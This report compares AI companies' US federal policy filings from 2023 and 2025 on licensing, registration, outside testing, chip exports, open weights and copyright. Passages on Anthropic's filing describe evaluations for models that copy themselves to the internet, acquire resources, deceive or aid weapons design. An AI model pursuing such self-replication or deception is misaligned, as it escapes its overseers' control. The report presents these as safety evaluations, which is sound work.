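# Safety content in AI companies' US policy submissions, 2023 to 2025

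## What are these submissions, and why compare 2023 with 2025?

When a US agency wants advice before it drafts a policy, it can publish a request for information (RFI), a notice asking the public for views. The written responses are called submissions, comments or filings. Between 2023 and 2025, federal agencies issued a series of RFIs about artificial intelligence, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems answered many of them. Because these submissions are public, dated and official company statements, they are one of the better records of what AI developers wanted from the federal government at a given moment.

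In 2023 the leading companies told agencies about dangerous capabilities in future models, how to test for them, and whether the government should license developers. In 2025 most of them wrote mainly about competition with China, energy, copyright and overriding state laws. Some of the companies may have dropped safety as a policy subject, but this change in topics doesn't establish that. The government asked different questions each time, and some of the older material may still appear under newer names. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the same companies' filings in both years.

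### How a request for information works

The agency publishes its notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with background, a list of questions or topics, and a deadline. Responses go into a docket, the public file for that consultation. Anyone may respond. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) was open to academics, industry groups, companies, state, local and tribal governments, and "any other interested parties". The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) promised in its *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) to consider each comment that followed the instructions, including personal stories about AI. Responding is voluntary and at the respondent's own expense, and each organisation may respond only once.

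A response commits neither the company nor the agency to anything. Both of those notices include a line from federal purchasing rules stating that responses "are not offers" and that the government cannot accept them to form a contract. The agency promises only to take the comments into account. A later notice, OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adds that OSTP will not reply to individual submissions or treat a response as a binding commitment to pursue the ideas in it. A company can therefore ask for licensing in one filing and leave it out of the next without breaking a promise, and an agency does not have to act on any request it receives.

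The rules for submissions affect what the filings can show. Agencies told respondents to leave out confidential and proprietary material, so a company's unpublished test results will not appear in a docket. OSTP limited responses to 10 pages in 2023, and the limit for the Action Plan in 2025 was 15 pages. Under a page limit, a company that writes more about biological weapons has less room for other topics, such as power lines, so how it divides the space is some evidence of its priorities. The instructions for another 2023 consultation set no page limit (Federal Register, 2023), so the length of a discussion there is weaker evidence of what a company ranked first.

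### The two main dockets and four others

The other consultation came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA published its request for comment on AI accountability on 13 April 2023 and accepted comments until 12 June. It asked how audits, assessments and certifications could give outsiders reliable evidence about an AI system, much as a financial audit does for a company's accounts. NTIA received roughly 1,447 written comments, which it planned to use in a report with policy recommendations (NTIA, 2023). OpenAI filed its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) on the last day and focused it on the company's own safety practices.

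The 2025 counterpart is the consultation on the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's statement of AI policy. The notice appeared on 6 February 2025 and the deadline was 15 March, so respondents had 37 days, compared with 60 for NTIA's consultation. OSTP ran the consultation through NITRD, a federal coordination office for computing research. After removing duplicates and responses that did not address the request, NITRD published 10,068 responses in a collection it dated 24 April 2025. Press reports from the preceding weeks put the number at nearly 9,000. The White House issued the finished plan on 23 July.

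The 2025 docket is about seven times the size of NTIA's, but the difference has almost nothing to do with the companies. If six companies each filed once, they would account for 0.06 per cent of the 10,068 responses, so findings about the whole docket are almost entirely about other respondents.

Four other consultations come in where they help to separate what companies wanted to say from what an agency had asked them:

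- OSTP's national priorities RFI of 26 May 2023 put 29 questions on subjects from national security to jobs and public services, with answers due on 7 July.
- The Copyright Office opened an inquiry into AI and copyright on 30 August 2023, and according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* it had drawn over 10,000 comments by that December.
- NTIA (2024) collected 332 comments on open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download.
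- OSTP's regulatory reform RFI of 26 September 2025 sought examples of federal rules that hinder AI, with answers due on 27 October.

NTIA's accountability docket and the Action Plan docket are an imperfect match because NTIA asked about one part of AI policy and OSTP asked about all of it. In 2023 a company could save its views on copyright for the Copyright Office a few months later, whereas in 2025 it had to fit them into the same fifteen pages as everything else. OSTP's national priorities RFI is in some ways a closer match to the Action Plan docket, since it came from the same office, covered a similar breadth and also had a page limit. This report still uses the accountability docket as the main point of comparison for 2023 because OpenAI and others set out in detail there how they thought outsiders should check their work. OpenAI also filed in the open-weights docket (OpenAI, 2024),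 so its positions can be compared at a point between 2023 and 2025.

### The change of administration

When companies answered NTIA in June 2023, the federal government had no general reporting rule for powerful AI models. President Biden created one on 30 October with the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It required companies developing the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, the security around them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order singled out models that could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global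 AI dominance", called for an action plan within 180 days, and told officials to find and undo any measures under the Biden order that stood in the way. The Action Plan notice, published two weeks after that, said the Biden order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate". Companies drafting their answers in March 2025 could have had little doubt about which arguments officials would welcome.

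### The companies and the terms

The comparison covers six companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google develops the Gemini models, and Microsoft, for years OpenAI's largest backer, builds AI into its office software and cloud service. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released its Llama models with open weights during this period. Amazon rents out computing power, sells access to its own and other companies' models, and has invested heavily in Anthropic. All six develop or sell frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. These models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, while companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also have cloud customers and data centres to consider, so their filings would probably cover more topics whatever their views on risk.

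*Safety content* here means text about catastrophic risk, evaluations for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, or oversight of developers. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm, for example through chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. These examples are close to the list in Biden's order. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Oversight covers outside checks such as audits, reporting duties, registration and licensing. For example, OpenAI suggested in its NTIA comment that future foundation models with significant risks might need registration and licensing, according to a summary in the trade publication Search Engine Journal.

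This definition is narrower than "trustworthy AI" in NTIA's notice, which also covered fairness and privacy. Biased hiring software does real harm, but a paragraph about it counts as safety content only if the company also proposes some outside check on developers. A drawback of the narrow definition is that a company could write a great deal about responsible AI in 2023 and still score low, which would leave little room for a decline by 2025.

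*Text share* is the percentage of a submission's length that a company gives to one subject. If two pages of a ten-page filing concern testing for dangerous capabilities, the share for that subject is 20 per cent. If the company keeps those two pages word for word in its next filing and adds five pages on energy and copyright, the share drops to 13 per cent, although the company has withdrawn nothing. A falling share should therefore always be checked against what the company proposed.

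Tech Brew's *Everybody has opinions on Trump's forthcoming AI Action Plan*, a press overview of the 2025 filings, notes that OpenAI used the word "freedom" 22 times in 15 pages. That count conveys the document's tone but very little about how much space the company gave each topic.

*Preemption* is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI asked for it in 2025, saying that state legislators had already proposed nearly 800 AI bills that year. Preemption can be compatible with oversight, since Congress could replace the state rules with a strict federal one. It is therefore worth checking whether each company asks for such a replacement as well as for preemption.

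### Three explanations to test

The simplest explanation for the change is that the companies' priorities changed. By 2025 they had larger businesses to protect and a government offering them lighter regulation, and safety rules may have become a lower priority or stopped being one. If so, specific requests should disappear. A company that had proposed licensing would stop proposing anything as strong, under any name, even in a consultation where it could.

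Another possibility is that companies changed their vocabulary but kept much of the substance. A company that wanted the government to test whether models could help with biological weapons could have called this AI safety in 2023 and national security in 2025. For example, Tech Brew reported that Anthropic's filing asked the government to improve its tools for gauging the risks of powerful models and to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's model-testing body. In June 2025 the department kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

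The government's language has moved in the same direction. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. It also finds that some tasks in a June 2026 Trump order resemble tasks in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. The two words differ in meaning, though. The service's example of a security concern is protecting AI from cyberattacks, and a company can guard its model against thieves without checking whether the model would help someone make a weapon. This explanation holds only if the same tests and duties reappear under the new label.

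Another possible explanation is that the agencies asked different questions. NTIA asked about audits and assessments, so companies wrote about them. Risk was only one of about twenty topics that OSTP listed in 2025, alongside others such as chips, data centres, energy, intellectual property and export controls. It therefore helps to distinguish prompted content, on subjects the agency named in its notice, from unprompted content, on subjects a company raised itself. If the questions explain most of the change, safety content should have fallen mainly where agencies stopped asking for it, and unprompted safety content should have held roughly steady.

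These explanations can all be partly true, and the mix may differ between companies. An executive who has lost interest in licensing has reason to be pleased when the government stops asking about it. The company's filing would look much the same as one from an executive who still favours licensing but sees no point in raising it with this administration.

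## What did the companies say about catastrophic risk in 2023?

In June 2023 OpenAI told NTIA that developers of the most powerful future AI models should need a government licence. Microsoft also asked for licensing. Anthropic didn't, but it wanted registration and outside testing to be compulsory. Google argued for leaving AI to existing regulators. Meta seems not to have answered NTIA. The companies had no common position in 2023, so it makes more sense to compare each company's 2025 filing with its own earlier one.

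These companies were also a small share of the industry respondents. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), NTIA's official account of the consultation, attributed about 175 of the comments to organisations. Some 48 per cent of those, or about 84, came from companies and trade associations. Several business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, preferred voluntary measures.

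### OpenAI's licensing proposal

The proposal fills the last of seven headed sections in OpenAI's comment, and it is only four paragraphs long. It covers "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". A foundation model learns from a large body of data and can then do many different tasks, as the models behind ChatGPT do. Products that OpenAI was already selling would presumably have needed no licence. The scheme would work roughly like this:

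1. The developer registers a training run that it expects to produce a highly capable model. OpenAI's reason was that officials could then see what was coming and design rules in time. It wanted any such registry to put the security of the information first.
2. If the new model is likely to be more capable than the models that developers have already shown to be safe, the developer needs a licence to create it.
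3. As a condition of the licence, the government can require the developer to assess the model's risks before deployment and to adopt state-of-the-art security and safeguards.
4. The government can also apply licensing rules to the companies that provide computing power, as a further means of enforcement.

Because the licence is for creating a model, a developer would need it before anyone could test the finished product, so officials would have to judge a forecast of the model's capabilities. The threshold for needing a licence would also rise each time someone showed a stronger model to be safe. OpenAI did not explain who would decide that a model was safe, or by what tests, and a regulator could hardly apply the rule without knowing that. The company acknowledged that "many open questions" remained about the design.

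OpenAI's comment has only one sentence on enforcing licences through computing providers. The idea probably rests on an earlier remark in the comment that OpenAI's methods need computing resources on a unique scale. If only a few companies can supply that much computing power, a regulator can monitor them, and a developer without a licence will struggle to find anywhere to train its model. OpenAI did not say whether providers would only check their customers' licences or need licences of their own.

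OpenAI compared its idea with licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. The comparison supports the principle of licensing, because failures in all four industries can hurt people who had no say in the risk. It is less useful for working out how to license AI, because aviation regulators have long experience of what to check on an aircraft, but in 2023 there was no agreed test for whether a language model was safe.

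Some also opposed the principle of licensing. R Street Institute's *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'* quotes the free-market think tank's own submission to NTIA, which objected that costly certification would treat new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent". That is a fair description of a licence, and the disagreement is about whether the possible harm is large enough to justify one. OpenAI tried to answer by limiting the licence to models beyond the existing frontier, and it asked that any new rules be scoped carefully so that all companies could still compete.

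In its comment, OpenAI firmly "supports" the development of registration and licensing requirements but is tentative on nearly everything else. It writes that registration "could be appropriate" and that developers "could be required" to hold a licence. OpenAI was publicly asking for a new federal power, but it did not present a finished regulatory plan and later withdraw it.

### OpenAI on dangerous capabilities and outside assessors

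In a section on testing, OpenAI wrote that the scale and severity of the risks grow as models become more capable, particularly if a malicious actor directs a model or if the model "is not properly aligned with human values". This covers the two usual worries about catastrophe, which are misuse by people and misalignment, where a system pursues something its developers did not intend. OpenAI was building evaluations for potentially dangerous capabilities, from simple automated tests to intensive evaluations by human experts, and called them an increasingly important building block for governing frontier AI. It did not list these capabilities, and the comment does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

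OpenAI was less definite about outside assessors. It said that independent assessments "may be increasingly valuable" but listed unsettled questions: how to choose assessors with the right expertise and incentives, what standard to hold a company to, and how an assessment could allow for a system that keeps changing. At the time, OpenAI recruited its own outside testers, mostly academics and industry professionals, and gave them early access to systems in development. A tester chosen by the company has some reason to stay on good terms with it. Goodman recorded a similar concern among other commenters, who feared that firms paying for audits would capture the auditors.

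Goodman also placed OpenAI among the commenters who thought voluntary commitments would be enough, which seems a little unfair. OpenAI supported voluntary testing for the time being and licensing for future models. It said companies could make voluntary commitments on pre-release testing "even before new laws are fully implemented", and elsewhere in the report Goodman credits it with considering a requirement for risk assessments.

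### Anthropic's risk threshold

Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* is 21 pages long and much more detailed. Its main idea is that the rules for a model should depend on what the model can do. The government would first fund research into safety evaluations, which researchers would use to define a risk threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which stricter treatment begins. The government would then require developers to evaluate every model against that threshold.

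Anthropic expected existing safety standards to be sufficient for a model below the threshold. The developer could release the model once someone had verified that the developer had complied with those standards. If a model was above the threshold and its safety assessments and protective measures were insufficient, the developer would halt deployment and notify regulators, who would review the case immediately. The developer could not release the model until it had appropriate safeguards.

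Anthropic's wording implies that a developer could release a model that crosses the threshold if its safeguards are good enough, but the filing does not say so explicitly. A dangerous capability would therefore trigger scrutiny but would not by itself keep a model off the market. The filing is also unclear about who first decides that the safeguards fall short. If the developer does, the scheme relies on a company to report a problem that will delay its own product.

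According to the filing, evaluators could, for example, test whether a model can upload itself to the internet and earn money, design weapons, or launch cyberattacks. They could also measure how much it shifts the beliefs of a varied sample of people. Anthropic wanted the government to fund and take part in tests for "deception and autonomy", which concern a model's own conduct as well as its usefulness to criminals.

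OpenAI's proposal would let the government stop a model before training. Anthropic's threshold for stopping a model would apply before release, when evaluators would have a real system to test. By then, however, the dangerous model would already exist and somebody could steal it. Anthropic addressed part of this problem by recommending strict security for a model's weights, or trained parameters, such as requiring at least two people to approve access to them.

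### The registry and compulsory testing

Anthropic also wanted the government to know about large training runs before they began. A developer would pre-register each one, confidentially, with the government of its home country. The filing suggests 10^26 floating-point operations as a plausible starting point for the requirement. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, so this is a 1 followed by 26 zeros of them, added up over the whole training run. The developer would report:

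- the model's size and type, and the computing power for the run
- the intended completion date
- a safety plan and a risk assessment
- its procedures for monitoring the run and halting it
- the team members responsible

Anthropic's answers on computing power are in some tension. In one, it rejected rules that rely on a model's size or computing power, because such limits go out of date and a smaller model may be more dangerous than a larger one. In another, it used computing power to decide which runs needed review. It called this a stopgap until better capability tests existed, which is reasonable because developers could calculate computing power in advance and the better tests did not exist yet.

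Pre-registration is weaker than a licence because the developer has to tell the government its plans but doesn't need approval. But Anthropic also listed stricter measures for the government to explore: a registry of who holds cutting-edge AI chips, safety verification of large new training runs, on-site or remote compliance monitoring, enforcement action against developers who broke the rules, and tracking of exports of model weights. With all of these in place, pre-registration would differ fairly little from licensing. *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, a table of company positions that Wei, Moulange and colleagues compiled from about nine hours of searching, puts licensing and registration in a single row and marks both OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters.

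In the most direct part of its filing, Anthropic asked the government to require outside red teaming before an advanced system could be released. The testers could be independent researchers with access to the model, or they could work through a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Anthropic added that good outside testing had to exist before the government could require it, since almost everyone with the necessary skill worked at private AI companies.

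Since November 2022, Anthropic had worked with the Alignment Research Center, an independent auditing partner, to test whether its model could "survive and spread", meaning copy itself and acquire resources. It learned that auditors find out too little if they can only use a model as a customer would. A model may manage a complex task only after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of that task, so an auditor who can't fine-tune it could miss an ability that a criminal would later bring out. But giving an auditor a full copy of the weights creates another way for them to be stolen. Anthropic was building a tool that would let auditors fine-tune the model without seeing its weights.

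The auditors were also not fully independent, because they still relied on the company staff who had built the models and were best able to draw out the models' hidden abilities. Anthropic admitted the conflict of interest and proposed temporary staff exchanges between companies and auditing bodies, which would spread the expertise but might also tie the two sides more closely together.

### What Anthropic wanted the government to fund

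Anthropic asked for more public funding for evaluation research, without giving a dollar figure, and named NIST as a natural place for the work. It also asked for grants for interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, and for more computing power for academics.

Anthropic argued that the money was needed because evaluation was harder and less mature than outsiders assumed. One test of social bias had taken seven doctoral students and a professor about two and a half person-years of work over six months, and there was still no public version that other developers could simply run. Many ready-made evaluations had not been scientifically validated. Anthropic also warned that failing to get dangerous information out of a model doesn't prove that the model can't provide it.

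If researchers could not yet measure the relevant capabilities, the government could not set the proposed threshold, and the duty to test models against it might never begin. Anthropic's position was consistent, since it asked for the research first, but the strictest part of its plan depended on a science still at an early stage.

Anthropic's requests also differ in what they show about the rules it was prepared to accept. Public funding for evaluations would have placed little burden on Anthropic and probably helped it. Compulsory registration, disclosure of evaluation methods and results, and outside red teaming would all have applied to its own products. In the filing's summary, Anthropic told the government to "require" pre-registration, but the matching heading in *Charting a path to AI accountability*, its post about the filing for the general public that same week, used the slightly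 softer "establish". Anthropic kept the mandate for red teaming in the post.

### Microsoft backed licensing and Google preferred sector regulators

Microsoft's filing contained six recommendations, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability*. One was a legal framework with licensing requirements for foundation models and for infrastructure providers, the companies that run the data centres. Microsoft is one of the largest of these providers, so the rule would cover its own cloud business. Microsoft also wanted public transparency measures, such as a registry of high-risk AI systems. This registry would list AI systems by their uses, while Anthropic's would record training runs before a model existed.

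Microsoft had already made the licensing request on 25 May in a policy blueprint, *Governing AI* (2023), which Goodman cites as support for a new regulator to run the scheme. According to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*, the blueprint also called for compulsory "safety brakes" for AI systems that control critical infrastructure. In July, Microsoft (2023) included support for licensing highly capable models in a list of voluntary commitments. On 12 September, the company told the Senate that it endorsed a licensing framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, with an independent body in charge. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) recommended that Congress put AI safety and security first among its priorities. That makes four endorsements in less than four months, and Microsoft's 2023 record on licensing is at least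 as strong as OpenAI's.

Google disagreed with OpenAI about who should regulate AI. Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) contrasted Google's filing with the position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wanted a new agency to license the technology. Google explicitly rejected a "Department of AI" and proposed a "hub-and-spoke approach", in which NIST, as the hub, would supply technical guidance and existing regulators would oversee AI in their own sectors.

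The argument for this arrangement is that the risks of an AI system depend a great deal on its use. A health regulator knows more about a diagnostic tool than a general AI agency would, and already has legal powers. The arrangement works less well for catastrophic risk. If a general-purpose model can help someone make a weapon, it can do so before any hospital or bank has bought it, and no sector regulator has an obvious duty to check for that danger. Goodman argued that foundation models carry risks across sectors and that some sector regulators lack the expertise to deal with AI. NIST could have filled part of the gap by writing tests, but its role in Google's plan was to inform other regulators.

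Wei and colleagues recorded Google as supporting independent evaluation before release, based partly on its NTIA comment. They also recorded it as supporting internal reviews before training. They found no statement from Google for or against licensing and registration.

| Company | Licence | Registration | Testing | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For future highly capable models | Large training runs | Risk assessment as a possible licence condition | Not specified in the filing |
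| Anthropic | Not proposed | Compulsory before large training runs | Compulsory outside red teaming before release | NIST for standards, registry body left open |
| Microsoft | For foundation models and infrastructure providers | High-risk systems | Impact assessments and red teaming, especially for high-risk systems | New agency, in its May blueprint |
| Google | No known support | No known support | Independent evaluation before release | Existing sector regulators, with NIST advising |

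### Meta, Amazon and the White House consultation

We found no NTIA comment from Meta. Search Engine Journal covered the four companies above and did not mention Meta or Amazon. Goodman discusses Meta's disclosures using documents that the company published with its Llama models. This suggests that Meta did not file a comment, but it is not a check of every comment. Meta may also have let a trade association comment on its behalf.

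If Meta did not comment, the 2023 docket is missing the company that licensing would perhaps have hurt most, because a developer that releases its weights can't recall them when a regulator objects. NTIA left the problems specific to open-weight models to a separate consultation in 2024.

No responses to OSTP's national priorities RFI from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta are readily available. Some of these companies may have filed one, so the lack of available responses is not evidence that they stayed silent. The 2023 side of the comparison therefore rests almost entirely on the NTIA filings.

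Meta and Amazon did take a public position in July 2023, when they joined the White House's voluntary commitments along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the start-up Inflection AI. The signatories promised to have testers attack their models before release and to report publicly on their safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities where publication was responsible. The commitments are much weaker evidence of support for oversight than a request for licensing would be, because the companies made promises about their own conduct and did not ask the government for any new power over them.

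### Catastrophic risk and ordinary product safety

Much of what the companies called safety in 2023 had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. OpenAI described automated evaluations for "safety oriented risks", and its examples were erotic content, hateful content and content about self-harm. It also described how it warns, suspends or bans users who break its rules. A company with a popular chatbot needs to do these things, but a model could pass all of those evaluations and still be able to help with a cyberattack. A search for the word "safety" would count these passages together with passages about catastrophic risk.

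Four of the seven headed sections in OpenAI's comment describe what the company was already doing:

- system cards, the documents in which it reports a system's behaviour and risks
- red teaming
- automated evaluations
- usage policies

By the time of its filing, OpenAI had published only two system cards, for GPT-4 and for the image generator DALL-E 2. The filing's three remaining sections cover dangerous capabilities, outside assessors and licensing. Even this filing, which people remember for its licensing proposal, was largely a favourable account of the company's existing practices.

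Red teaming can look for racist answers or for instructions on making a weapon, so it belongs partly under catastrophic risk and partly under other harms. OpenAI's section on it mostly refers to potential harm in general. Anthropic was more specific, describing red teaming that ranges from soliciting biased responses to drawing out dangerous behaviours. Its filing has the most explicit catastrophic-risk language of the group, including references to weapons design, self-copying models and an outside effort to detect "existential risks". It also has long passages on social bias, toxic text, watermarks and the ownership of AI-generated work.

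Microsoft and Google seem to have written mostly about ordinary risks rather than catastrophic ones. Search Engine Journal reported that Microsoft proposed impact assessments, documentation, data management and extra oversight of high-risk systems. Microsoft's stated aim was to keep machines "under human control", which sounds like a concern about losing control of advanced AI, but Microsoft apparently said little about catastrophe even while asking for strong oversight. The journal's account of Google's filing is mainly about fairness, privacy, transparency and risk assessment. These are trade press summaries, which could have left out a paragraph on biological weapons, so they are only moderate evidence of the filings' language.

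Other commenters on the docket had different priorities. About 47 per cent of the individual commenters were alarmed that AI developers were training on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. This was their most common concern by Goodman's count. Another major theme was fear of malicious use and of AI systems without sufficient controls, but the harms people had in mind included discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy as well as breaches of safety and security.

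## What did the companies ask for in 2025?

In 2025 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon mostly asked the government to help their businesses grow. They wanted electricity, training data, federal customers and fewer limits on what they could sell or release abroad, and they presented many of these requests as ways to stay ahead of China. OpenAI and Google kept some safety content, but none of the five seems to have asked for a binding requirement that developers test their models or show that the models are safe. Anthropic, the sixth company, kept more content about frontier risk than the other five.

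Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the company's 15-page filing on 13 March. Google's 12-page *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) has the same date. Meta gave its filing to a technology newsletter, and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes from it. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) summarises Microsoft's filing, and PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan* covers Microsoft and Amazon. PYMNTS gives Amazon only four bullet points, so Amazon's filing may include requests that the article omits.

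### Chip exports and the three tiers

The companies' arguments about exports mostly concerned the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration announced on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced American AI chips most of them could import. According to *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation and how best to thwart China* (Meyer, 2025), the rule was meant to stop China from obtaining the chips through third countries.

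OpenAI proposed keeping the three tiers but changing which countries belonged in each. The left-hand version below draws on Meyer and on GZERO Media's *Did Biden's chip rules go too far*.

| Tier | Biden rule | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|
| I | Fewer than 20 countries, including Canada and the UK, with few limits | Countries that commit to "democratic AI principles" and are unlikely to let chips leak, with no national caps |
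| II | Most countries, including India, Switzerland and Israel, with caps on chips | Only countries with a history of letting controlled chips or technology reach Tier III, with stricter security and a route into Tier I |
| III | Rivals such as China and Russia, with no access | China, countries aligned with it and countries under a US arms embargo, with controls on more kinds of chips and components |

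This would give American companies many more customers. Lehane explained the plan in sales terms. The "total addressable market" was the whole world except China and its few allies, and the "serviceable addressable market" was the countries that would prefer to build on democratic technology. He wanted the government to win over as many of those countries as possible.

In return, data centres in Tier I countries might have to avoid dealings with the military or intelligence services of Tier III countries, use no Chinese-made equipment such as Huawei's Ascend chips, stay under the control of companies based in Tier I, and protect model weights from theft. A buyer in Tier II could still get advanced chips by meeting the same conditions and adding further protections, such as hardware mechanisms that make diversion harder.

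Tier I is for countries that accept democratic principles and guard their chips, and Tier II is only for countries that have let chips leak, so a country that guards its chips but doesn't accept democratic principles fits neither. OpenAI also didn't explain who would judge whether a country was using AI to promote freedom. The judge would be under pressure to be generous, because so many sales would depend on the decision.

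Microsoft also wanted more countries in the top tier. In February its president, Brad Smith, argued in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race* that countries short of American chips would turn to China. He called the unchanged rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the US, leaving less than $40 billion for other countries. Smith's examples of badly treated countries included Poland, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. GeekWire noted that Microsoft and other large technology companies had major data centres in the places he named.

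Microsoft did not want to scrap the whole rule, though. Meyer reports that it asked for more resources to enforce one part, which allowed the most advanced chips only in data centres that the US government had certified as secure. Microsoft was worried about Chinese companies renting computing power from small data centres in Asia and the Middle East that don't ask who their customers are. This is a real loophole, since a company can rent a chip without importing it. Closing it would also move business from small uncertified providers to large certified ones, presumably including Microsoft.

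Google, itself a U.S. cloud provider, disliked the rule more generally. It supported the security goals but complained of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It asked for quicker export licences and for more resources, including AI tools for catching smugglers, for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Of the four companies in Meyer's comparison, only Anthropic wanted tighter limits on the middle tier.

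In May 2025 the government announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Winston & Strawn's *US asks for input to shape global AI strategy* (2025).

### Meta's case for open weights

Meta was more worried about export controls on models than on chips. In most of its filing, it argued for open-weight models such as its own Llama, which it calls open source. An exporter can choose which countries to ship chips to, but a developer can't limit open weights to certain countries. An export control on open weights would therefore be close to a ban on releasing them.

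Meta had reason to expect such a control. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* recounts that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee responded by calling for the ENFORCE Act, which could effectively stop American companies from releasing open weights.

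Meta argued in its filing that export controls would let companies such as DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds". DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose R1 model, also free to download, had alarmed Washington early in 2025 by performing about as well as some American models. Meta reasoned that developers around the world will build on a free model, and will use a Chinese one if American companies can't supply one. Platformer noted that Meta did not mention the military use of Llama.

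Meta's argument works best when American and Chinese open models are about equally good. In that case, withholding Llama denies China very little, and American companies lose their influence abroad. If an American open model were well ahead, releasing it would give Chinese developers, including military ones, a better model than they could get at home. A general rule against controls would allow these dangerous releases too.

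Meta was arguing mainly against members of Congress, since the companies that sell closed models did not argue for restricting it. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one and wrote that any controls on weights should balance protecting American technology with spreading it. Google did not discuss open weights. Axios reported that IBM, which favours open models, wanted controls on hardware rather than weights.

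The companies differed because they had different things to lose. OpenAI sells access to models that stay on servers it controls, so a rule against publishing weights would barely have affected its main business. It did, however, ask for restrictions on a competitor. Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", and his possible conditions for Tier I data centres included a ban on Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. Keeping a Chinese model out of critical infrastructure has a real security rationale, but a ban would also remove a free alternative to OpenAI's paid products.

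Meta got most of what it wanted. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) encouraged open-weight models and called for leading American ones "founded on American values". Meta's own commitment to open models was more flexible than its filing suggested. By August 2026, the company had a closed flagship model, Muse Spark, and was returning to open models with a smaller series trained from it, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again as Zuckerberg media blitz emphasizes battle against Chinese rivals* (2026).

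### Is fair use a matter of national security?

Fair use is the doctrine in American copyright law that allows some uses of a work without the owner's permission. AI developers rely on it because they train their models on enormous amounts of copyrighted text and images. In 2025 the courts had not settled whether it covers training. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the developers on this question, counted 39 open copyright cases against them in its *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*. Some plaintiffs wanted developers to pay damages, destroy data sets and retrain models.

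OpenAI's argument that fair use is "a matter of national security" goes roughly like this:

1. Training is fair use, because a model learns patterns from works and does not reproduce them for the public.
2. Chinese developers will use copyrighted data whatever American law requires.
3. Access to more data makes for better models.
4. Without fair use, American companies would lose that data while their Chinese rivals kept it.
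5. America's lead is narrow, as DeepSeek had shown, so the race would be "effectively over", and losing it would endanger national security.

The claim about Chinese developers is plausible, but OpenAI offered no evidence for it beyond China's general support for important industries. Lehane wrote that there was "little doubt" that these developers would have unfettered access to data. Chinese companies can ignore many American laws, and the government does not usually excuse American companies from a law for that reason alone. Even if Lehane was right, OpenAI needed to show that this particular law would do exceptional damage.

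That depends on whether companies would lose the data if they lost fair use, since they can also pay for it. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, proposed collaborative licensing in its filing, according to Just Security. More than 400 Hollywood figures signed a submission saying that AI companies should negotiate licences as other industries do. Platformer called it "absurd" to suggest that the US would immediately lose to China if its companies had to pay.

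The copyright scholar Sag (2025) gives the best reply in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*. He calculated that the *New York Times* would need about 158,500 years to produce 15 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that models learn from. Developers would need deals with a vast number of owners, many of them hard to find, and Sag called licensing on that scale "a fantasy". He did see a place for licensing unusually good collections, and AI companies had already signed some licences with large media companies. His calculation is strong evidence that licensing can't supply everything developers use now, but it doesn't measure how much worse a model would be without the works its developer couldn't license.

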